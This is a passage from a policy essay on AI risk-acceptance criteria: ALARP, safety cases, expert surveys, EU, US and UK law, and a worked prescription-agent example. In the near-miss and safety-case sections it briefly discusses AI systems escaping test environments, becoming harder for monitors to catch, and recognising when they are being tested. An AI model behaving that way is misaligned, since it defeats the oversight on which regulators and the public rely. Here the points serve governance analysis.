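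ALARP therefore doesn't resolve the difficulty. It can still require measures that take little effort and plausibly help, such as keeping a dangerous model off the internet during testing. But it adds little to the analyst's assumptions about probability and value when the decision is whether to build the model at all.

### Accidents that allow no correction

Irreversibility would remain a problem even if everyone agreed on the probability and the size of the loss. Comparisons with existing systems and human workers are useful partly because people survive accidents and study them. Aviation regulators took their limits from the crash record, and the American nuclear safety goals followed the accident at Three Mile Island. A regulator who sets such a standard too low can raise it after seeing the deaths that result.

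A regulator who compares AI systems only by expected deaths per year could rate two systems as equally safe even though their total expected deaths differ widely. Suppose two systems each cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. The first kills about 1,000 people in its first year, after which investigators find the fault and the developer repairs it. The second has a 1 in 8 million chance each year of killing everyone. Its first year almost certainly passes without incident, so nobody investigates, and the system stays in use for 50 years. The first system causes about 1,000 deaths in all, and the second causes 50,000 expected deaths.

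A permanent loss of human control could be just as irreversible, even if it killed nobody. Courts and insurers couldn't help either, because they act after the harm, when there might be nobody able to make the responsible company pay.

Delay is also irreversible for a patient who dies while waiting for a better treatment. Someone who cares only about people now alive may give this real harm nearly as much weight as the danger that caution is meant to prevent. But a society that has been too cautious can still change its policy.

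Societies can correct course after most disasters, even terrible ones. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Some panel members expected such events to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. That is reasonable if small failures come first and share a cause with the large ones. But this kind of correction would not help against a system that behaved well until its operators could no longer stop it.

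### Comparing near misses

One response to all three problems is to compare events that do happen. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk estimate against smaller, more common disasters. Suppose a model of AI risk predicts that AI systems will escape from test environments twice a year and cause a catastrophe once every million years. If operators record 20 escapes in a year, there is little reason to trust the model's prediction about catastrophes.

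*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such models as Bayesian networks, which link events in a diagram and give each event a probability that depends on the events leading to it. Analysts can then update the whole estimate when they get new evidence about one step. Two cases from 2025 already provide some such evidence. Early that year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI agent to steal and ransom data from 17 organisations within a month. By November 2025, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

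A rising number of near misses can justify stricter safeguards or a halt. Near-miss counts can also show that one system is more dangerous than another, if both would cause a catastrophe by the same route. But they can't show that either system is safe, because nobody has observed how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. The same ten escapes a year would mean a yearly risk of about 1% if one escape in 1,000 ends in catastrophe, but one in a million if one in 10 million does.

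Developers can also weaken the evidence by acting on it. If a company trains its model against the escape attempts that its monitors detect, the number of detected attempts may fall either because the model is safer or because it has become harder to catch.

### Ranking without absolute numbers

Many decisions require knowing only which option is riskier. A model with access to a company's payment system is more dangerous than the same model without it, whatever the probability of disaster. People who disagree about absolute risk may also agree about ratios. The panel's median forecasts imply that a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, and a forecaster could accept that ratio while thinking both probabilities are ten times too high.

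Karger suggests that the two sides in the tournament might agree on policies more easily than on probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 0.38% could both support making developers liable for harm. This approach is useful for measures with small downsides, but less useful for a measure like a year's delay, whose downsides are large enough that an eightfold difference in risk can change whether it is worthwhile.

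A ranking can justify choosing the safer of two options, but it can't show that this option is safe enough. Russian roulette is safer with one bullet than with two, but it is still too dangerous to play. Likewise, a new model that is safer than the last may still be too dangerous.

### Using bounds

An upper bound can show that a risk is acceptable without anyone knowing its exact value, but only if the bound is low enough for the stakes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider safety, describes a team of physicists who calculated that the chance of destroying the Earth was below 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". With 6.5 billion people alive, a risk at that bound would have meant 1.3 million expected deaths. After a critic pointed this out, the team tightened the bound to 1 in 50,000 and stopped judging what risk was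 acceptable.

The bound of 1 in 5,000 meant that this particular argument could not justify running the collider. The true risk may have been far lower, or even zero.

The safety argument for the later Large Hadron Collider was much better because it had three layers. Several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would evaporate. If those theories are wrong, a stable black hole should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If that is wrong too, the survival of dense stars shows that such black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

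Independent layers greatly reduce the effect of a flaw. In the earlier example, a second argument with its own 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would cut the flaw's contribution from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion. But if both arguments relied on an assumption that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the contribution could not fall below 1 in 100 million.

Ord and colleagues still thought the collider's safety report was not enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the report's whole argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantive argument that it was that low. Many physicists would consider the chance obviously low, given how strange the physics would have to be. CERN, the collider's operator, went ahead.

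AI developers can't use the physicists' strongest argument, that similar particle collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years, because highly capable AI has no comparable natural record. Bounds on AI risk are more practical when they come from limits on what a system can access. A model that controls only one warehouse's heating can't destroy more than the warehouse, whatever its error rate, provided it really has no other access.

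### An argument in place of a number

Finally, a regulator could require a convincing argument that the system is safe, rather than a probability. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry take this approach to AI that could automate AI research. The advantage is that the system stays off unless the developer can make the argument, so nobody has to calculate how dangerous it is.

The quality of such arguments varies a lot. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for citing evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack without explaining how the evidence supports that claim. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case approves a decision without scrutinising it. They argue that passing tests is not enough either, since what makes aircraft safe is not the absence of crashes in test flights but the decisions engineers make throughout development.

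Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases aren't meant to map every route to harm or estimate how likely and severe each one is. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases, not to be replaced by them. Ord and colleagues suggest using two teams, which would help here. One team would try to assess the risk objectively and the other would try to demonstrate a danger, and they would then criticize each other's work in rounds.

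A strong argument can justify a narrow use, such as running a model on an isolated computer where it can output only a score from 1 to 10. The argument no longer holds if someone connects the computer to the internet. It is much harder to justify releasing a capable agent that may recognise when it is being tested, because its good behaviour in tests is then poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

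The formula for flawed arguments applies even when the argument contains no numbers. If a safety case concludes that a catastrophe is impossible, the formula's first term is zero, but its second term still includes the chance that the case is wrong. A regulator who accepts the case also accepts that chance, even if no one has written it down.

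## Who chooses the reference point, and what the law now says

A regulator who accepts a safety case accepts the remaining danger on behalf of everyone the system could harm. A company that sets its own threshold does the same without having been elected or appointed to do so. The choice of reference point also favours some people over others. ALARP weighs a developer's costs against other people's safety. A comparison with competitors' models helps whoever wants to release the next model, and a fixed limit favours people who gain little from AI over people who might gain a lot.

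### The case for leaving it to developers

Frontier developers know their models best and usually see new dangers first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. Letting companies design their own risk management avoids fixing a bad rule in law, provided the companies disclose their evidence and somebody checks it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verification of AI, argues in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that any attempt to write perfect rules and freeze them will fail.

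This is a good argument for letting developers estimate the risk, but a weak one for letting them decide how much is acceptable. Suppose a developer's engineers correctly calculate that a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Knowing how the model works doesn't help them judge whether those people should have to bear that risk. The company also profits if the risk is judged acceptable.

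American politicians and campaigners mostly object to this conflict of interest. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asks the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), cites social media as an example of what happens when technology companies regulate themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims still rely on tests by the developers or by vendors they select.

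### The case for elected governments

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, and a government can force a company to hand over evidence or stop.

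Under British driving law, for example, engineers still contribute essential knowledge, but they don't choose the standard their own product has to meet. Parliament chose the careful and competent driver as the reference point, a government department is writing the detailed principles, and manufacturers will supply the evidence.

But governments have their own interests. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the British government has focused on AI's benefits for economic growth, although it has also acted to reduce some risks, especially to national security. A government that hopes AI will raise tax revenue or give it an advantage over a rival country may tolerate more risk than its citizens would.

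A government also answers only to its own voters. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request in the summer of 2026, and launched it widely after officials gave what Axios called a green light. If such a model could help cause a global catastrophe, about 96% of the people at risk would be non-Americans, who have no vote in choosing the government that approved it. The British committee points out that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction.

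### Consent and compensation

Nobody can escape the risk of a global catastrophe by moving away, which people who live near a chemical plant can at least try to do. It is therefore natural to ask for the consent of everyone exposed to the risk. Many people don't know when AI affects them, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights notes, so their continued use of ordinary services is not consent.

Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. If one person in a billion refused, eight people could block a model everyone else wanted. Caution also imposes risks without consent, because a patient who dies waiting for a drug that AI would have discovered never agreed to the delay. In practice, consent has to mean either some form of representation or payment for bearing the risk.

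Payment in advance would be expensive. At HSE's value for preventing a death, a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the most that MEM allows, is worth about £23 to each person. A developer that imposed this risk on everyone would owe

8 billion people × £22.64 ≈ £181 billion a year.

If the payments instead reflected what people in each country would accept, poorer people would receive less for the same risk. Paying people would still not mean they had consented unless they could refuse the money.

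Making developers pay after harm occurs is more practical. The Future of Life Institute wants strict liability for developers of the most advanced systems, who would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The institute reasons that care can't eliminate risks nobody can anticipate. For less advanced systems, it would presume negligence and, as ALARP does, put the burden of proof on the developer.

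Strict liability partly removes the need for anyone to choose a reference point. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to keep reducing risk until the next measure costs more than the harm it would prevent. This resembles ALARP with a disproportion factor of 1.

The institute would also make developers jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full loss from any one of them. This would help when an attacker used two companies' models and each company blamed the other. In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

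The weakness of liability is that a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a release would earn a company £1 billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. At HSE's value for preventing a death, the harm would be about £2.3 trillion, so the expected harm is £2.3 billion, more than twice the profit. But if the company is worth £500 billion, its own expected loss is at most £0.5 billion, so it still expects to gain from the release. If the disaster happened, the victims' families would receive at most about 22p for each pound of harm.

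### What experts told the Oxford survey

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) asked specialists who should set the limits. The researchers invited 379 people, most from an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

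| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

The least popular of the 98 statements was one that would leave the decision to companies. One of the most popular, at +1.54, was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

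The participants favoured a broad panel but didn't want to give everyone an equal voice. They rated input from academic institutions at +1.43, from AI companies at +1.12, from the people most affected at +1.04 and from the general public at +0.66. Some worried that people without technical knowledge could contribute little. That worry justifies not asking the public how likely a model is to escape its developer's control, but people can still say what chance of escape they would tolerate once somebody has explained the likely consequences.

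The experts' answers about the rule itself resembled HSE's three regions, though they weren't asked to choose a whole framework. They supported a level above which risk is unacceptable (+1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (+0.91). Between the two, they agreed that companies should adopt further measures unless the costs were grossly disproportionate (+0.90). They were neutral about Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from the risks people take in daily life (−0.02).

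They were also exactly neutral, on average, about barring the release of a system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. Many therefore seem to want an upper limit that a company may sometimes exceed. They agreed much more strongly (+1.49) that exceeding the threshold should lead to closer scrutiny before release.

The survey shows what one professional community thought in 2024, before AI agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it assumed thresholds are desirable. People in the private sector were much less keen to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, at −0.08 compared with +0.70 for everyone else. This comparison between sectors deserves particular caution because every published private-sector average in these comparisons is a multiple of one twelfth, which suggests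 that each is based on only about 12 people's answers.

### What the public would tolerate

The same project ran an online consultation open to anyone, and 45 people took part. Twelve called for expert assessment when setting thresholds, and eight called for public consultation. Thirteen discussed limits based on the probability and severity of harm, though one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The participants chose to log in to an OECD website to discuss risk thresholds, so they are not a representative sample of the public, and these counts can't show how much risk most people would accept.

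Opinion polls show which way people want AI policy to move, but not how much risk they would accept. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a poll for the newsletter *Transformer* found that voters want the next American president to back an AI slowdown. Someone could want a slowdown because of a 10% chance of catastrophe, a one in a million chance, or worries about jobs.

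Asking people to name a tolerable chance of catastrophe would probably not settle the matter. The public's estimates of extinction risk changed enormously after people saw the odds of some rare events. Answers about tolerable risk are unlikely to be more stable, since both involve very small numbers that people seldom use.

A better survey would ask people to choose between options, because people accept a risk only as part of an option. For example, it could describe a model that would prevent 10,000 deaths a year in their country but add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people there. The added risk amounts to only 10 expected deaths a year, so anyone who rejected the model would show a strong aversion to large accidents. Researchers could vary the numbers to find where people change their answers. The answers would still depend on whether people believed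 the estimates.

### The European Union: each company justifies its own limit

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. Schuett and colleagues explain that the Act identifies these models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. This threshold determines which models need scrutiny but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

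The Act's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, leaves that decision to them. A provider must define and justify its own acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The criteria are normally tiers of model capability, and the provider must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

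The duty to justify the criteria is important because a company that accepted a one in ten yearly chance of disaster would have to defend that number to officials, who could challenge it. But there is no official limit to compare it with, so two companies could offer plausible justifications for limits that differ a hundredfold.

The Code also accepts a form of equivalence, in which a provider can avoid independent outside evaluation of a model by showing that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. This saves effort on minor updates, but relies on the earlier judgement that the reference model was acceptable.

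The Oxford survey described a similar arrangement, in which governments set outer bounds and companies set their own thresholds within them. The experts were neutral about it (−0.03).

### California and New York: severity without a probability

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

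HSE's limit for major accidents also starts at about 50 deaths, but it comes with a maximum yearly frequency. SB 53 doesn't set a maximum frequency or forbid any level of catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing the risk, follow it and report serious incidents. A company could comply by honestly publishing and following a framework that allowed a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year, but it would break the law if it published a limit of one in a million and secretly exceeded it.

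The words "single incident" also exclude deaths that happen separately. A medical chatbot that killed 8,000 people a year, one at a time, would not pose a catastrophic risk under this definition. Other laws might apply, but the frontier framework wouldn't have to cover it.

According to Ziosi, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy by trusting companies to design their own practices while officials verify their claims. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring published safety frameworks. This approach is a sensible first step, because a government that knows very little about a risk will struggle to set a good limit, but until somebody sets one, the companies choose the reference point.

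New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, probably by weighing the danger against the burden of avoiding it. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

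### The federal bills of late 2026

Washington is also debating whether the federal government or the states should choose the reference point. A June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years and created a voluntary federal testing programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators in September wanted to override state AI laws, but also to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

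By December there were three serious bills that would leave stronger state laws in place. None has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues describe large differences:

| Bill | Who tests the models | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model meets safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary can block it if it seems "unacceptably dangerous" |
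| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer obtains approval first |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard |

The journalists' summary, "unacceptably dangerous", is not yet a risk acceptance criterion, because officials could reach different decisions depending on whether they compared a model with its competitors, with human experts or with a fixed limit. The SAFE AI Act would make the government responsible for choosing the reference point, which is the main change from current state law.

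The bill would also give the government emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). That wording fits an agent already attacking a power grid better than it fits a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone. The second danger amounts to 8 million expected deaths a year, but it may never look immediate.

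One provision of the SAFE AI Act would judge each model partly by how far its capabilities exceed those of earlier models, which is an unusual reference point. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such limits would give regulators time to learn from each step, but they wouldn't cap total growth. If capabilities were allowed to double every year, they could still grow a thousandfold in ten years. Most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

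The MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff introduced on December 3 according to the Targeted News Service, would in effect turn the current practice of government approval into a formal licensing system. The FRONTIER Act relies more on licensed verifiers. Their independence would depend on how they win business, because if developers could freely choose among them, a strict verifier might lose customers to a lenient one. The government would then have to be willing to withdraw a lenient verifier's licence.

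Penalties also affect how much risk companies take. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting a full year would cost at most $365 million. A company that earned $1.2 billion a year from a model could pay the fine and still make money, unless it faced several violations at once or an order to stop.

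### The first gap in British law

Britain has no law for frontier AI safety. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others include the lack of any power to obtain access to models, require evidence of safety before release, or restrict or halt a deployment.

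The order makes sense. An official with the power to halt a model still needs to know how dangerous it must be to justify halting it, and a company preparing safety evidence needs to know what that evidence should establish. But a threshold without those powers would be little more than advice.

The committee proposes several approaches that would have to work together, including laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention. A duty to prevent harm would need a stated point at which developers have done enough, which the original wording of the EU AI Act lacked. The convention would address the problem that Parliament can't control what American and Chinese companies build.

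The British government normally has two months to reply to such a report, so its reply would be due around January 18, 2027. For now, Britain relies on AISI, which tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation. AISI is not a regulator, so it could not stop a developer from releasing a model that AISI judged too dangerous.

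## One AI agent judged by every rule

An official who can block an AI system could approve or reject it, depending on the rule. In Utah, a chatbot can now renew prescriptions with no doctor involved, which no other American state had allowed. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wants the pilot stopped. State and federal laws don't technically allow such renewals, but Utah officials waived the requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

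The case below concerns a similar agent, but all its numbers are invented. The agent renews prescriptions for 4 million patients. Clinicians doing this work cause 10 deaths a year, for instance by renewing a drug that has become dangerous alongside a newer one. The agent causes 5 deaths a year through ordinary errors. It also has a 1% chance each year of receiving a faulty update that kills 500 patients before anyone stops it. Its expected deaths are

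5 + (0.01 × 500) = 10 a year.

A rival agent already on sale causes 12 deaths a year among the same number of patients.

### The first verdicts

| Rule | Arithmetic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm than human performance | 10 deaths against 10 | Fails |
| Overall at least as safe as the existing system (GAMAB) | 10 deaths against 10 | Passes on the total |
| No more dangerous than the rival | 10 deaths against 12 | Passes |
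| MEM, at most 10 in a million per person | 10 ÷ 4 million = 2.5 in a million | Passes |
| British limit for 50 or more deaths, 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 100 | Fails by a factor of 50 |

The first two rows differ only because one rule requires the agent to cause less harm than clinicians, while the other requires it to cause no more. The agent's record probably wouldn't show the tie, because the agent has a 90% chance of going ten years without a faulty update. In that case it would have caused about 50 deaths, compared with about 100 for clinicians.

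The verdict under GAMAB changes if large accidents count separately, as they do in the French guide. Clinicians make mistakes one patient at a time, so they pose no risk comparable to an update that kills 500 people. The agent's fewer ordinary errors could not offset that risk.

The comparison with the rival is of little use for judging the effect on patients who now rely on a clinician. The agent saves 2 lives a year if it takes all its patients from the rival, but none if it takes them all from clinicians. A worse version that caused 11 deaths a year would still be safer than the rival, even though it would cause one more death a year than the clinicians it replaced.

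MEM would allow 40 deaths a year among 4 million patients, four times the agent's 10. The agent's average risk to each patient, 2.5 in a million a year, is not unusual for a useful technology. HSE put the yearly risk of death from electricity at about one in a million, and noted that electricity saves many more lives than it takes. But the agent's figure is an average. If all 10 deaths fell among 200,000 patients on blood thinners, each of them would face a yearly risk of 50 in a million, five times MEM's limit.

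The result under MEM also stays the same however many patients use the agent. If 40 million patients used it and each faced the same risk, the agent would cause 100 deaths a year, and a faulty update would kill 5,000 people.

The British limit is the only one of the five that assesses the faulty update by itself. It's debatable whether the limit should apply, because HSE says it applies directly only to major industrial installations. The operator couldn't avoid it by arguing that the victims would be far apart, because HSE counts a pipeline that crosses the country as a single industrial activity. A stronger argument would be that patients benefit from the agent, whereas many people who live beside a chemical plant don't benefit from the plant. That might justify a more lenient limit, though perhaps not one 50 times more lenient.

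### Whether to pay for a staged rollout

The operator could release each update in stages, watching for harm before giving it to everyone. Suppose this costs £20 million a year, mostly for extra monitoring, and cuts deaths from faulty updates by 95%. It would avert 4.75 expected deaths a year. At £2 million per death averted, a round number close to HSE's, the ratio of cost to benefit is

£20 million ÷ (4.75 × £2 million) ≈ 2.1.

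Under ALARP, the operator may refuse to pay for the rollout if the disproportion factor is 1, but must go ahead with it if the factor is 3. At a factor of 3, the rollout would be required at any cost up to £28.5 million a year.

HSE's inspectors would start from a different factor. Their rule of thumb for risks to the public is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. A factor of 2 would require spending of up to £19 million, which is £1 million less than the cost, so the operator would not have to pay. But at HSE's actual value of £2,264,000 per death, the limit would be £21.5 million and the operator would have to pay.

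A factor as low as 2 would be hard to defend here anyway. *COMAH Safety Reports*, HSE's guidance on major chemical hazards, quotes advice from HSE's solicitor that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". If the British limit applied to the agent, the risk would be in the unacceptable region, and the operator couldn't use the cost as an excuse for not reducing it.

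The 4.75 deaths averted per year are an average that no actual year will match. In 99 years out of 100, the operator spends £20 million on the rollout and saves nobody, and in the other year it saves 475 people. Haugen and Rausand give this as a reason to consider the largest possible loss as well as the expected one. Having so many years without a benefit also makes the rollout easy to cut from a budget. After nine such years, a manager could point out that the operator had spent £180 million and saved nobody.

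### The verdicts after the rollout

With the rollout, expected deaths fall to 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 a year. The agent now causes 47.5% fewer deaths than clinicians and less than half as many as the rival. Individual risk falls to 1.3 in a million. The agent therefore passes the comparison with humans, which it failed before, and passes the other two more easily. GAMAB's total improves too, but the agent would still fail the French guide's separate test if a faulty update could kill many people at once.

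The British verdict depends on how the rollout achieves its 95%. Suppose each update goes first to 5% of patients, and the operator always finds any fault at that stage. The yearly chance of a faulty update is still 1%, but it would kill 25 people instead of 500. The British limit applies only to events that kill at least 50 people, so the agent passes.

Now suppose the operator catches 19 out of 20 faulty updates before they hurt anybody and misses the other one completely. The agent then has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of killing 500 people, which is still 2.5 times the limit. Both versions avert the same number of expected deaths for the same money. If the British limit were extended at a slope of −1, both versions would exceed it by the same factor, 25.

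Under ALARP, the operator should now focus on ordinary errors. With a factor of 3, it is worth spending up to £30 million a year to prevent all 5 deaths from ordinary errors, but at most £1.5 million a year to eliminate the 0.25 deaths a year that faulty updates still cause.

### A model that could cause human extinction

Now suppose the agent runs on a general-purpose model whose release adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths a year. The staged rollout stays in place but does not reduce this risk.

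Regulators can choose from several proposed caps on yearly risk. Stuart Russell's, as quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, is between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Kent (2003) proposed a much stricter cap in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper on the safety of particle colliders. Kent started from British rules for radioactive waste, which cap the yearly risk of an accident that kills about 5 people at one in a million. Killing the 6 billion people then alive would be over a billion times worse, so the same standard would cap the yearly risk of that at about one in a million billion.

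The table gives the largest yearly chance of extinction that each rule would allow the agent. For the natural extinction rate, it uses the tightest upper bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated.

| Rule | Largest chance allowed | Verdict on 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | Passes |
| MEM, for the agent's patients | 1 in 115,000 | Passes |
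| Fewer deaths than clinicians, counting only patients | 1 in 840,000 | Passes |
| Natural extinction rate | 1 in 870,000 | Passes |
| 5% of that rate, as in MEM | 1 in 17 million | Fails |
| Russell's cap | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Fails |
| 0.1% of the natural rate, as in the American nuclear goals | 1 in 870 million | Fails |
| Fewer deaths than clinicians, counting everyone | 1 in 1.7 billion | Fails |
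| British limit extended at slope −1 | 1 in 800 billion | Fails |
| Kent's cap | 1 in a million billion | Fails |

The British limit, which was not designed for extinction, is so lenient here because, as written, it treats the death of 50 people the same as the death of everyone. MEM has a similar weakness, since each patient's risk rises only from 1.3 to 2.3 in a million.

The comparison with clinicians depends on whose deaths are included. A health service that looked only at its own patients would count 5.25 expected deaths from prescriptions and 4 from extinction. This total of 9.25 is below the clinicians' 10, so the service could truthfully report that the agent was safer for its patients. It would leave out the other 7,996 expected deaths from extinction, which would be among people who are not its patients.

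Whether the new agent looks safer than a rival depends partly on the rival's model. If both agents run on the same model, they share its extinction risk, and the new agent looks safer because it causes fewer prescription deaths. If the rival runs on a separate model with an equal but independent risk, the new agent still looks safer, even though releasing its model has nearly doubled the total risk. But if the rival's model were even 0.1% safer, the new agent would fail a comparison that counts everyone's deaths, because the rival's 8 fewer expected extinction deaths a year would outweigh the new agent's 6.75 fewer prescription deaths. If only patients' deaths counted, the new agent would pass even against a rival whose model posed no extinction risk, by 9.25 deaths to 12. The operator could argue that the model would exist with or without this agent, so withdrawing the agent would save nobody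 from extinction. That may be true, but every company that builds on the model could make the same argument. A regulator should therefore judge the extinction risk once, when the developer wants to release the model, rather than leave it to whoever approves prescription software.

ALARP would make the developer spend heavily to reduce the risk. Removing it completely would be worth 8,000 × £2 million = £16 billion a year, or £48 billion with a factor of 3. Even with a factor of 1, a £100 million measure would be compulsory if it cut the risk by more than one part in 160. These calculations apply the £2 million value beyond the small risks it was meant for, but cheap measures would be worth taking even if the value were much lower.

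Passing the test against natural extinction is weak reassurance, because the true natural rate may be far below 1 in 870,000. *Extinction of the human species* counts five mass extinctions in the past 500 million years, or one every 100 million years on average. The model's extinction risk is 100 times that rate. Kent describes a stricter "asteroid test" that people involved in collider policy discussed. Under this test, a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity, roughly one in a billion a year. The model would fail this test by a factor of 1,000.

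Kent doesn't find such tests convincing. Nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year on the grounds that far more people die naturally, and asteroid impacts may be avoidable, since people could learn to deflect asteroids. But no developer could produce evidence that a model met Kent's own cap, even though the cap ignores future generations. Counting them would make it 10 million times stricter.

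Kent also suggests asking whether the authorities would allow a project that was certain to kill the expected number of people, a simpler test that is more useful here. No health service would accept 8,000 certain deaths a year to prevent about 5 prescription deaths. The answer might change if the same model also prevented 20,000 deaths a year through medical research. But someone averse to large accidents would demand more, because extinction would leave nobody to benefit.

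### What would reverse each verdict

The chance of a faulty update is the least certain number in the original case, and changing it can reverse every verdict on the agent before the rollout:

| Verdict when the chance is 1% a year | Reverses when the chance |
|---|---|
| Exceeds the British limit | falls to 0.02% |
| ALARP requires the rollout, with a factor of 3 | falls below 0.7% |
| No safer than clinicians | falls below 1% |
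| Safer than the rival | rises above 1.4% |
| ALARP does not require the rollout, with a factor of 1 | rises above 2.1% |
| Within MEM | rises above 7% |

UKOPA warns that inputs can be wrong by a factor of three. An error that large here would put the true chance anywhere between about 0.3% and 3%. Four of the six verdicts could change within that range, but MEM's and the British limit's would stay the same.

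Other inputs can reverse a verdict even if the chance of a faulty update is exactly 1%. The agent would beat clinicians if the count of 10 deaths under their care left out 3 patients a year who die because they run out of medicine while waiting for a renewal. It would lose to the rival if the rival's developer fixed enough errors to bring the rival's deaths below 10. It would fail MEM if all the deaths fell among fewer than a million of its patients. It would pass the British limit if the operator could stop a faulty update before it killed 50 people. With a factor of 1, the rollout would become compulsory if its cost fell below £9.5 million a year.

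The table of allowed chances gives the extinction risk at which each verdict on the model changes. If the model's risk were 1.2 in a million instead of one in a million, it would fail both the natural-rate test and the comparison that counts only patients.

Ten years without a faulty update would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance of one is below about 26%. The operator would still not know whether the agent met even MEM, the most lenient rule in the original case.
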